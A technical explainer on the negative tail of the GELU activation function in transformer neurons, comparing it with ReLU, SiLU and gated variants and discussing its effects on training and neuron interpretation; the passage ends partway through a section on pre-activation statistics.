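# GELU's negative tail and the behaviour of transformer neurons

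## Neurons, pre-activations and activation functions in a transformer

The Gaussian Error Linear Unit (GELU) is an activation function, a fixed function applied to the number each unit of a neural network computes. GELU returns large positive inputs almost unchanged and gives outputs close to zero for strongly negative inputs. For inputs slightly below zero, its output is small and negative, and this dip is GELU's negative tail. The older rectified linear unit (ReLU) has no such tail because it returns zero for every negative input.

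In *Three Decades of Activations*, a survey of 400 activation functions, Kunc and Kléma (2024) explain that without one of these nonlinear functions between its layers, a typical network could only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it had. The choice of activation function affects what the network can learn. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, it also affects how researchers interpret individual units.

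### One neuron, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole transformer in terms of this vector. The vector starts as a learned representation of the token, and each layer updates it by addition. An attention block adds information from this and earlier positions. A feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then takes the vector at one position as input and adds its output to that vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

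An MLP consists of neurons. In its simplest form, each neuron contributes as follows:

1. The model normalises the residual stream, which brings the vector to a standard scale. Llama 2, for instance, divides it by the root mean square of its entries, and older models also subtract the mean.
2. The neuron takes the dot product of the normalised vector with its read vector, a list of learned weights. The result is the pre-activation.
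3. The activation function converts the pre-activation into the activation.
4. The neuron multiplies its write vector, a second list of learned weights, by the activation, and the model adds the product to the residual stream.

The neuron's contribution is *f*(*r* · *x*) *w*, where *x* is the normalised stream, *r* is the read vector, *w* is the write vector and *f* is the activation function. The output of the MLP is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. Some models add a constant, the bias, to the pre-activation, but many recent ones leave it out.

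As a toy example of a negative pre-activation, suppose that the normalised stream is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the read vector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0). The dot product is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0, so the pre-activation is −0.5. ReLU turns this into 0, and the neuron adds nothing. GELU turns it into about −0.15. If the write vector is (2, 0, −1, 0), the neuron now adds roughly (−0.31, 0, 0.15, 0), which amounts to subtracting a scaled-down copy of the write vector. If adding the write vector would directly raise the score of some next token, subtracting it directly lowers that score.

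A neuron with a negative output subtracts only a little, since GELU's output never falls below about −0.17. But an MLP sums the contributions of many neurons. The fairly small baseline model in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) has 3,072 neurons in each MLP and 768 numbers in the residual stream. If thousands of neurons each subtract a little, the total could be considerable, or the terms could largely cancel, and GELU's formula alone does not determine which.

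### Three curves

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, developed GELU from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. They imagined a neuron that randomly keeps its input or replaces it with zero, and is more likely to keep larger inputs. GELU is the neuron's average output. They describe GELU as weighting an input by its magnitude rather than gating it by its sign, as ReLU does. They also tried a similar function, the sigmoid linear unit (SiLU), also called Swish, which multiplies the input by its logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

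| Function | Positive input | Slightly negative input | Strongly negative input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Returns it unchanged | Exactly zero | Exactly zero |
| GELU | Returns most of it, and nearly all of it once it is large | Small negative output | Almost zero |
| SiLU (Swish) | Returns most of it, approaching the full value more slowly than GELU | Negative output that can go deeper than GELU's | Returns towards zero more slowly than GELU |

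In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments on images, speech and tweets, networks with GELU generally did better than networks with ReLU. Some margins were narrow. When labelling parts of speech in tweets, for example, the median error was 12.57% with GELU and 12.67% with ReLU. None of the networks was a transformer, an architecture that first appeared in 2017. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested that GELU may help a network approximate complicated functions because it is curved and falls before it rises. They did not test the negative tail separately from the rest of the curve.

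### Gated neurons

Most current language models use a more elaborate neuron with two read vectors. In the gated MLP, one read vector gives the gate value and the other gives the linear value. The activation function applies only to the gate value. The neuron then multiplies the two, and this product scales the write vector:

activation = *f*(gate value) × linear value

The design is called SwiGLU when *f* is SiLU, GeGLU when *f* is GELU, and ReGLU when *f* is ReLU. Papers often call the linear value the "up" or "in" value.

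Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that an ungated GELU neuron can add its write vector strongly but can subtract it only weakly. A gated neuron can do either strongly, because its linear value doesn't pass through an activation function and can take either sign. The multiplication can also magnify the negative tail. If GELU returns −0.15 for the gate and the linear value is 8, the activation is −1.2, which is several times larger in magnitude than the lowest value an ungated GELU neuron can reach.

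### From ReLU to SwiGLU

Before ReLU, the logistic sigmoid was the dominant activation function, according to Kunc and Kléma. It flattens for large inputs of either sign, which makes gradient-based learning difficult. The original 2017 transformer used ReLU. Early language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 later used GELU, which became the standard choice, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026).

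*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) traces gating to the LSTM, a recurrent network of the 1990s that predates the transformer. Dauphin and colleagues later used gated linear units in convolutional language models, and Shazeer brought gating to the transformer's MLP. A gated MLP has three weight matrices where an ordinary one has two, so he cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep parameters and computation equal. He then trained each version to fill in missing stretches of text and calculated its log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on text held out from training.

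Among the ungated versions, the choice of activation function made almost no difference. ReLU reached 1.677, GELU 1.679 and Swish 1.683. The gated versions did better, with ReGLU at 1.645, SwiGLU at 1.636 and GeGLU at 1.633. ReGLU has no negative tail in its gate but achieved most of the improvement. Using GELU in the gate instead brought a further 0.012. That last gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because Shazeer ran each full-length training only once, and four shorter runs of each version had standard deviations of up to 0.010. The evidence for gating is much stronger than for any particular activation function in the gate. Shazeer offered no explanation for the results, crediting them to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

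PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all use SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Raschka's survey of open models, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated April 2026), lists the switch from GELU to SwiGLU among several "minor refinements" to a design that has stayed structurally similar since GPT-2. *Prox* (July 2026) calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated unit and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples of models that use it.

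Two open-weight releases modify SwiGLU. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes its version as "unconventional" because it limits the range of values and adds a residual connection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its models keep linear values between −10 and 10 and cap gate values at 10. DeepSeek introduced these limits to suppress extreme values that were destabilising training. It set no lower limit on the gate value, but one at −10 would have changed very little, because SiLU's output there is only about −0.0005.

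Some models use alternatives to SwiGLU. Google's Gemma 2 models use GeGLU, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) includes a Gemma model among its GELU-gated test cases. The Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and returns exactly zero for negative ones. *Training nGPT* (2026), which uses that architecture, found that training loss was up to 1% lower with SwiGLU than with squared ReLU. So a capable model can work without a negative tail, though most developers of open models now choose a function that has one.

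GPT-2's neurons have one read vector and use GELU, while a typical model of 2026 has gated neurons and uses SiLU. A finding about small negative activations in GPT-2 may therefore not hold for Qwen3, where SiLU's output is multiplied by a linear value that can enlarge a small negative number or reverse its sign.

### Reading a neuron

Interpreting a neuron means explaining, in terms people can understand, what makes it active and how it then affects the model's output. Researchers have mostly done this by looking for what the passages of text on which the neuron is most active have in common, or by examining which next tokens its write vector favours. Gerstner and Schütze also compare the read and write vectors, which shows whether a neuron strengthens or removes the direction it detects.

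A monosemantic neuron responds to one recognisable feature, such as French text. Researchers who interpret neurons hope to find such neurons, but many are polysemantic and respond to several features with no obvious connection, such as French text, chess notation and closing brackets. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents features as overlapping directions, so that each feature involves several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features.

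Researchers disagree about how much this undermines the study of single neurons. Gerstner and Schütze review the criticisms, including that of Millidge and Black, who often found interpretable directions in MLP weights that did not correspond to individual neurons. They also describe a middle position, held by Gurnee and colleagues, that features correspond to small groups of neurons, which may contain just one neuron.

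There is nevertheless a mathematical reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them. Ferrando and colleagues begin with a network that has two weight matrices and no activation function. If someone rotated the vector between the two matrices and built the reverse rotation into the second matrix, the network's output would stay the same. The individual entries of that vector would therefore have no special meaning.

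When an activation function acts on each entry separately, rotating the pre-activations before applying it and rotating back afterwards can change the result. For example, ReLU maps the pre-activations (1, −1) of two neurons to (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The axes that the neurons define therefore matter to the computation, and researchers call them a privileged basis. This gives training some tendency to align features with neurons, but alignment is not guaranteed.

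An ungated ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its pre-activation is negative, so a researcher who looks only at the passages with the highest activations misses no output from the negative side. A GELU neuron still produces a negative output when its pre-activation is moderately negative, and the list of highest activations omits it. Gerstner and Schütze remark that Swish and GELU "are often seen as essentially ReLU", and they report neurons for which this is clearly wrong.

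### What the region below zero might be for

Trained models may make no real use of the negative region, and the tail may be a by-product of choosing a smooth curve. If so, replacing every negative pre-activation in a trained GELU model with zero would barely change its predictions, and treating GELU as ReLU would be a harmless simplification.

The tail might instead help mainly during training. ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so a token that puts an ungated neuron below zero produces no gradient for that neuron's weights. GELU and SiLU have a slope there, at least for moderately negative inputs, so such tokens can still update the neuron's weights. A model that benefited this way might perform well after training even without its negative activations. Comparing models trained with different activation functions could reveal such a benefit, but would not show what any particular neuron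 does with a negative input.

The negative region could also be part of what the trained model computes. A neuron might distinguish two similar inputs by giving them negative activations of different sizes, or it might subtract its write vector in contexts where doing so improves the prediction. Removing the negative values would then damage the model, and an interpretation based only on positive activations would miss part of what the neuron does. The role of the negative region may also differ between neurons in the same model.

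## The shape of GELU below zero, compared with ReLU, SiLU and others

GELU's formula determines how much a neuron can output at each negative pre-activation and how strongly training can adjust the neuron there. We can't tell from the formula whether a trained model uses that output, but we can rule out some possibilities. At a pre-activation of −5, for example, GELU's output is about −0.0000014, which is practically zero in an ordinary ungated neuron, so any use of the tail has to happen much closer to zero.

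### Averaging over a random switch

GELU multiplies its input by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal random variable is no greater than *x*:

GELU(*x*) = *x*Φ(*x*)

The standard normal distribution is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The height of the curve at *x* is its density, φ(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / √(2π), and Φ(*x*) is the area under the curve to the left of *x*. So Φ rises from 0 to 1 as *x* increases, and equals 0.5 at *x* = 0.

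Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that ReLU and dropout both multiply a neuron's input by either zero or one, ReLU according to its sign and dropout at random. In the random neuron they built from the two, the chance of keeping the input is Φ(*x*), so the average output is

Φ(*x*) · *x* + (1 − Φ(*x*)) · 0 = *x*Φ(*x*)

An input of −0.5 is kept about 31% of the time, which gives an average output of −0.154. An input of −2 contributes four times as much when it is kept, but that happens only 2.3% of the time, so the average is −0.046. The shape of the tail depends on both the input's size and its probability of being kept. Far enough to the left, the probability falls faster than the size grows, so the average approaches zero.

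GELU uses the average of this random switching, so it doesn't draw any random numbers. But Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they could train competitive networks on handwritten digits and speech with the random switching as the only nonlinearity.

"Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" uses the normal distribution because neuron inputs tend to follow one, especially with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each neuron's inputs during training. If the inputs are standard normal, Φ(*x*) is the share of them that lie below *x*, so GELU scales each input by its rank among the others. In a transformer, the inputs may not be standard normal, because only the residual stream is normalised and the pre-activations computed from it can have any mean and spread.

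Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, gives a second reading of the same formula that doesn't need this assumption. Suppose a neuron passes its input on only if the input clears a threshold, and the threshold is itself a standard normal random number. The chance of clearing it is Φ(*x*), so the average output is again *x*Φ(*x*). Other thresholds produce other familiar functions:

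- A threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU.
- A threshold from the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails, gives SiLU.
- A threshold spread evenly between −3 and 3 gives hard swish, a cheap stand-in for SiLU in small vision networks.

A negative input can get through, and produce a negative output, only if the threshold sometimes falls below zero. Rossi also tries an exponential threshold, which is never negative, and the resulting function is exactly zero for all negative inputs, like ReLU.

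### Slope, minimum and inflection points

The product rule gives GELU's slope:

GELU′(*x*) = Φ(*x*) + *x*φ(*x*)

For a negative input, the two terms of GELU's slope, Φ(*x*) and *x*φ(*x*), have opposite signs. As the input rises towards zero, it becomes less negative, which raises the output (the term Φ), but GELU also passes on a larger share of it, which lowers the output (the term *x*φ). The first effect is stronger at −0.5, where the slope is 0.309 − 0.176 = 0.133, and the second is stronger at −1, where the slope is 0.159 − 0.242 = −0.083. They cancel at about −0.752, where GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.170.

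Li, Ma and Wu (2020) calculate GELU's second derivative as (2 − *x*²)φ(*x*) in *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms*. This is zero at ±√2, or about ±1.414, so the curve has inflection points there. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses these points to find the largest and smallest slope over any interval of inputs.

GELU's slope is almost zero far to the left. It falls to its lowest value, about −0.129, at x = −√2, then rises to its peak of about 1.129 at x = √2, crossing zero at x = −0.752 and reaching 0.5 at the origin. Beyond the peak it settles back towards 1. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives the same two extremes. Because the slope crosses zero exactly once, the curve has a single minimum. GELU is non-monotonic, since it falls before that minimum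 and rises after it.

SiLU, *x*σ(*x*) with σ the logistic sigmoid, has the same general shape as GELU on a larger scale. Its minimum is about −0.278, at an input of about −1.278, and its inflection points are at about ±2.40. Kunc and Kléma list SiLU's outputs as starting from −0.5, which is below the function's actual minimum.

### Why a smooth curve dips at all

A smooth version of ReLU doesn't obviously need a dip. The natural candidate would have a slope that rises steadily from 0 to 1, as Φ does. Rossi shows what goes wrong. Every function whose slope is Φ(*x*) has the form

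*x*Φ(*x*) + φ(*x*) + *C*

for some constant *C*. With *C* = 0, the function fades to zero on the far left, but it gives 0.399 for an input of zero. With *C* = −0.399 it passes through the origin, but then strongly negative inputs all give −0.399. No constant fixes both ends.

GELU drops the term φ(*x*) instead, so it is zero at the origin and almost zero on the far left. Dropping this term adds *x*φ(*x*) to the slope, which produces the dip. Any continuous function that is zero at the origin, approaches zero on the far left and is negative in between must fall and then rise, so a designer who wants this shape can't use a monotonic function.

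The expression *x*Φ(*x*) + φ(*x*) has a meaning of its own in inventory theory, which is where Rossi takes it from. It is the average amount by which *x* exceeds the random threshold, counting zero whenever it falls short. An average of amounts that are never negative, and sometimes positive, must be positive. So *x*Φ(*x*) is always greater than −φ(*x*), and for negative *x*

|*x*Φ(*x*)| < φ(*x*)

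*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit on the tail from a standard inequality for the normal distribution. The limit is loose near the origin and tight further out. At an input of −0.5, the limit is 0.352 and the tail's true size is 0.154. At −3, the limit is 0.0044 and the true size is 0.0040.

The bound implies that GELU's tail shrinks abruptly, because φ has the square of the input in its exponent. SiLU's tail shrinks roughly like |*x*|e^*x*, with no square in the exponent, so it lasts much longer. At −5, SiLU's output is still −0.033, more than 20,000 times the size of GELU's.

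### Two approximations with different tails

Φ has no simple closed form, so Hendrycks and Gimpel offered two substitutes that are quicker to compute:

- 0.5*x*(1 + tanh[√(2/π)(*x* + 0.044715*x*³)])
- *x*σ(1.702*x*)

They used the first in all their experiments, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives it as the approximation in its description of GPT-2. Both formulas multiply the input by a logistic sigmoid, since 0.5(1 + tanh *u*) equals σ(2*u*). (Kunc and Kléma list the sigmoid version of the first formula as a separate activation function, SiELU.) The main difference is the first formula's cubic term, which brings the sigmoid towards zero faster for strongly negative inputs.

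The choice between exact GELU and its approximations hardly matters close to zero. At −1, exact GELU gives −0.1587, the tanh form −0.1588 and the sigmoid form −0.1542. At −3 the values are −0.0040, −0.0036 and −0.0181, so the sigmoid form's tail is more than four times as deep as exact GELU's. A difference of 0.014 is unlikely to change a model's accuracy much, but it could mislead a researcher who measures small negative activations and assumes the wrong version.

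### GELU beside five other functions

Three more functions are useful for comparison. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant, here 0.01, which Kunc and Kléma report as the recommended setting. The exponential linear unit (ELU), in its standard form, returns e^*x* − 1 for negative inputs. Softplus is ln(1 + e^*x*), which equals SiLU plus the term that corresponds to φ(*x*) in Rossi's construction. The values below follow from the formulas.

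**Output**

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Leaky ReLU | ELU | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.109 | −0.0025 | −0.221 | 0.576 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 | −0.005 | −0.393 | 0.474 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 | −0.01 | −0.632 | 0.313 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 | −0.02 | −0.865 | 0.127 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.0040 | −0.142 | −0.03 | −0.950 | 0.049 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.0000014 | −0.033 | −0.05 | −0.993 | 0.0067 |

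**Slope**

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Leaky ReLU | ELU | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.438 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.260 | 0.01 | 0.607 | 0.378 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0.072 | 0.01 | 0.368 | 0.269 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.085 | −0.091 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.119 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.088 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.0000071 | −0.027 | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

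Only GELU and SiLU have outputs that fall below zero and then return toward it as the input decreases, which gives them a negative slope over part of their range. ELU instead levels off at −1, a contrast that *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) also draws. An ELU neuron therefore subtracts its full write vector whenever its input is strongly negative. Leaky ReLU keeps falling, very slowly, without limit. Softplus is always positive, so a softplus neuron always adds at least a little of its write vector.

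In the row for −2, GELU has risen nearly three quarters of the way from its minimum back to zero, while SiLU has risen only about a seventh of the way. Treating SiLU as a slightly different GELU can therefore lead to mistakes.

### One output from two inputs

GELU falls and then rises as its input increases, so every output between −0.170 and zero comes from two different negative inputs. For example, pre-activations of −0.5 and about −1.05 both give −0.154. Later layers receive only the activation, so they can't distinguish the two inputs using this neuron alone. ReLU loses much more information because it maps every negative input to zero, whereas GELU maps −0.25 to −0.100 and −0.75 to −0.170.

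To the left of the minimum, GELU also reverses the order of inputs, so a pre-activation of −3 gives a higher activation than one of −1. This complicates any method that ranks tokens by a neuron's pre-activation to interpret its weights, such as the one in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026).

The slope's change of sign also affects training, because the gradient at the pre-activation is the gradient at the activation multiplied by the slope. When a higher activation would reduce the loss, a training step moves a pre-activation of −0.5 up towards zero, since the slope there is positive. It moves a pre-activation of −2 further down, since the slope there is negative and the output becomes less negative as the pre-activation falls. When a lower activation would reduce the loss, both pre-activations move towards −0.752.

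*GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the negative slopes as minimal and suggests this may be an advantage early in training. They are small compared with an active neuron's slope of about 1, but at −√2 the slope is still around an eighth of that, which is enough to move a neuron's weights over many steps if the gradients consistently point the same way.

### The same neuron at different scales

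Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by any positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So multiplying a neuron's read vector and bias by 10 and dividing its write vector by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, list this rescaling among the symmetries of ReLU networks.

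Multiplying a ReLU neuron's pre-activation by a positive factor and dividing its write vector by the same factor leaves its output unchanged, but the same rescaling changes a GELU neuron's output. At a pre-activation of −0.5, a GELU neuron adds −0.154 times its write vector. With a factor of 10, the pre-activation becomes −5 and the neuron adds about −0.00000014 times the original write vector, so the tail has almost no effect. With a factor of 0.1, the pre-activation becomes −0.05 and the neuron adds −0.240 times the original write vector. This is close to −0.25, half the original pre-activation, because GELU is roughly *x*/2 for inputs near zero. A ReLU neuron would add nothing in any of these cases.

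Kang, Yang and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026), in *IGLU*, describe the two extremes with the family *x*Φ(*ax*). As *a* grows, the function approaches ReLU, and as *a* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a straight line. Standard GELU has *a* = 1, but a network can get the effect of any other positive *a* by learning longer or shorter read vectors.

*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) proves that GELU(γ*x*)/γ never differs from ReLU(*x*) by more than 1/(γ√(2π)), or about 0.4/γ. It uses this bound to convert a ReLU transformer construction into a GELU one with the same number of layers and neurons.

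The exact gap between GELU and ReLU is smaller. For a positive input *x*, GELU is below ReLU by *x*(1 − Φ(*x*)) = *x*Φ(−*x*), which is also the depth of GELU's tail at −*x*. The gap is therefore the same at *x* and −*x*, and its largest value after rescaling is 0.170/γ.

A single ReLU neuron can't imitate GELU as well as GELU can imitate ReLU, because no rescaling of a ReLU produces a dip. Li and colleagues show that a small network of several ReLU units can approximate one GELU as closely as one likes.

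Knowing that a model uses GELU isn't enough to tell how large its neurons' negative outputs are in practice, because that depends on their pre-activations. A neuron whose negative pre-activations mostly lie around −5 behaves almost exactly like a ReLU neuron. One whose pre-activations stay between −0.1 and 0.1 is nearly linear, and its negative outputs are about as large as its positive ones.

### A worked example: an offset or a signal

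The numbers in this example are invented, and the results are calculated from the GELU formula. Suppose a neuron detects one feature. Its bias is −1, and the feature adds 2 to the pre-activation when present. Overlapping features add interference between −0.3 and 0.3.

When the feature is absent, the pre-activation lies between −1.3 and −0.7. ReLU gives exactly 0 over this range. GELU gives between about −0.13 and −0.17, so interference that varies by 0.6 changes the output by only about 0.04. With GELU, the neuron therefore subtracts a nearly fixed amount of its write vector regardless of the interference.

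When the feature is present, the pre-activation is around 1, so ReLU gives 1 and GELU gives 0.841. Leaving out interference, the difference in output between present and absent is 1 for ReLU and 0.841 − (−0.159) = 1 for GELU. The differences match because GELU lies below ReLU by the same amount at −1 and at 1. In this example, the GELU neuron works like a ReLU neuron with about 0.15 subtracted from its output, and a bias elsewhere in the model could cancel that offset. Someone who ignored the tail would miss the offset but no information about the feature.

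If the bias is changed to −3 and everything else stays the same, the pre-activation lies between −3.3 and −2.7 when the feature is absent, and GELU gives between about −0.002 and −0.009. When the feature is present, the pre-activation lies between −1.3 and −0.7, and GELU again gives between −0.13 and −0.17. ReLU gives 0 in both cases, so it carries no information. The GELU neuron outputs almost nothing without the feature and subtracts some of its write vector when the feature appears. The entire signal now comes from the tail, and a list of the neuron's highest activations would show passages in which the feature is missing.

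If the feature added 4 rather than 2, the same neuron would output roughly 0.84 with the feature and almost 0 without it, which is very close to what ReLU does. The tail can act as an offset, act as a signal or have no effect, depending on where the pre-activations fall, and the activation function alone doesn't determine that.

### The "dying ReLU" argument

People who prefer GELU to ReLU often point out that ReLU neurons can stop learning during training. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that this happens when weight updates push a neuron's pre-activation below zero for every input, so the neuron receives no gradient. Its activation is also always zero, so the write vector gets no gradient either. Kunc and Kléma add that this can happen after a single update with a large gradient, and that the neuron may never become active again.

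The argument only applies to neurons whose input to the activation function is negative on all of the training data. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand still learns from that token. Even a dead neuron in a transformer may recover, because the layers before it keep changing and could later make its input positive.

GELU has a nonzero slope at every negative input except −0.752, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* repeats the common claim that this mitigates the dead-neuron problem. The claim is reasonable near zero, since a GELU neuron with an input of −0.25 gets about 30% of the gradient it would get with a slope of 1.

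At more negative inputs, GELU's gradient soon becomes too small to help a neuron recover. *Tangma* (2025), which proposes a different activation function, argues that GELU's gradients are already small between −3 and −1 and that this slows learning. Kang and colleagues object that Φ shrinks so fast below zero that strongly negative inputs leave almost no gradient, and that GELU can't guarantee any given neuron a useful one. The slope table supports this. At −5, a GELU neuron's gradient is less than a hundred-thousandth of an active neuron's, so over any realistic training run it is as stuck as a ReLU neuron at the same input.

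The sign of the slope weakens the case for GELU a little more. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always around −2, but the model would do better if the neuron were active. Training then favours a higher activation, but because GELU's slope is negative there, the gradient pushes the pre-activation further down and makes the problem worse. Leaky ReLU's slope is only 0.01 below zero, but it is positive, so the gradient pushes the pre-activation back towards zero. SiLU has larger gradients than GELU below −2, but its slope is also negative below about −1.28, so it has the same problem.

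Kang and colleagues replace Φ with the cumulative distribution function of the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. In its basic setting, their function has a slope of about 0.0016 at −5, which is positive and more than 200 times the size of GELU's negative slope there. But while GELU's output approaches zero for very negative inputs, theirs levels off at −1/π, or about −0.32, so a neuron with a strongly negative input keeps subtracting part of its write vector.

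*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) avoids this trade-off by treating the output and the gradient separately. The network computes ordinary ReLU outputs, which are exactly zero for negative inputs, but calculates gradients using the slope of a smooth function. One such function takes its negative side from GELU. The network can therefore have nonzero gradients for negative inputs without any negative activations.

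It is also unclear whether dying neurons make transformers much worse, since ReLU and GELU performed almost equally well in Shazeer's ungated models.

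## Where the inputs to trained neurons fall

How much GELU's tail matters in a trained model depends on which pre-activations its neurons receive. Researchers can record these by running text through the model.

### A histogram of 1.2 billion pre-activations

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin trained a model on the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 3,072 GELU neurons. He recorded 1.2 billion pre-activations and found that 63.3% were below −0.752, the input at which GELU reaches its minimum. So most of the time, a slightly higher input would have slightly lowered the neuron's output. Estimates from three training runs that differed only in their random starting weights and data order ranged from 59.8% to 62.0%.

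The sample covers little text for its size. The model has 36,864 neurons, so recording all of them at only about 33,000 token positions would produce 1.2 billion values. Still, the runs agree closely enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figure is much higher than it would be in an untrained network. *Spike No More* (2023), a paper on stabilising training, treats weights and layer inputs as normally distributed, which makes half of the pre-activations negative. If the pre-activations were standard normal, as in the argument that motivated GELU, only 22.6% would lie below −0.752. Training must have moved the distribution to the left, because a wider spread couldn't explain the difference. A symmetric distribution centred on zero has less than half of its values below −0.752, however wide it is.

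Oskin reports the share below −0.752 but not the share below zero, and many distributions fit his figure. The three normal distributions that follow, calculated for illustration, each have 63.3% of their values below −0.752.

| Standard deviation | Mean | Share below 0 | Share below −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.92 | 97% | Almost none |
| 1 | −1.09 | 86% | 3% |
| 2 | −1.43 | 76% | 22% |

At least three quarters of the inputs are negative in all three cases. In the narrowest distribution, nearly all the negative inputs fall between −3 and 0, where GELU's output can be considerable. In the widest, more than a fifth of all inputs fall below −3, where the output is at most about 0.004 in magnitude. The real distribution combines neurons with different means and may not be normal.

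Oskin's model has no bias terms to hold the pre-activations down, but he describes how the residual stream can supply a bias. A few of its coordinates are large and almost the same on every token. If *m* is the average input to an MLP, the vector *u* = *m* / (*m* · *m*) therefore has a dot product of about 1 with nearly every input. Subtracting *t* times *u* from a neuron's read vector lowers its pre-activation by about *t* on every token. Oskin uses this method to keep neurons that he adds to the model quiet. Training could produce the same offset in the model's own neurons, which would explain why their inputs are mostly negative even without bias terms.

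Pre-activations can shift to the left without GELU's dip. Oskin also trained a model with the logistic sigmoid, which has no dip, and its pre-activations lay even further left. A plausible reason is that a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 at zero and needs a strongly negative input to bring its output close to zero. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the activation function, because the sigmoid model also had different attention heads, and one version had a small training reward for activations near 0 or 1.

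Other models may have quite different distributions. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) reports on language models of 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch with four activation functions ranging from SiLU to ReLU. Their pre-activations started with the same distribution but gradually diverged, and the ReLU model's became more concentrated around zero. Two released models, Llama and Falcon, also differed a lot from each other. Oskin's 63.3% is therefore a poor guide to a SwiGLU model.

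Kang and colleagues estimated a tail index of 20.7 for the extreme pre-activations in a trained GPT-2 small. With a tail index of α, the chance of exceeding a large value *t* falls roughly like *t*^−α, so at 20.7 a value is more than a million times less likely to exceed 2*t* than *t*. ResNet-20, an image network, had much heavier tails, with an index of 10.4. Very large pre-activations thus seem to be rare in GPT-2 small, but the index doesn't measure which side of zero most values lie on.

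### Neurons that recur across training runs

A histogram of all pre-activations combines neurons that may behave very differently. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports statistics for each neuron separately. The models were Pythia-160M and versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, all small models of an older design with ungated GELU neurons.

They mainly asked whether models trained from different random starting weights develop the same neurons. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of four other models for the neuron whose activations correlated most with it over 100 million tokens. Some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they could find after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5,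 a cut-off they admit has no principled basis. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

Universal neurons typically had a large negative bias, a strongly negative average pre-activation and a low firing rate, meaning their activations were rarely above zero. Their pre-activations also had high skew (a measure of asymmetry) and high kurtosis (a measure of how much rare extremes matter), so they were usually negative and occasionally very positive. Gurnee and colleagues would expect this pattern from a monosemantic neuron, which responds only when its feature is present. Many of the universal neurons had clear interpretations, such as a particular word, a position in the text or a medical context.

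The other neurons, more than 95% of those in each model, usually had pre-activations with a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution. Such a neuron has no obvious boundary between "on" and "off", because its pre-activation varies smoothly across the whole range.

Under GELU, what a universal neuron outputs while its feature is absent depends on how negative its bias is. If interference from other features moves the pre-activation up or down by 0.5, the formula gives these outputs:

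| Range of pre-activations | Range of GELU outputs |
|---|---|
| −1.25 to −0.25 | −0.170 to −0.100 |
| −2.5 to −1.5 | −0.100 to −0.016 |
| −4.5 to −3.5 | −0.0008 to −0.00002 |

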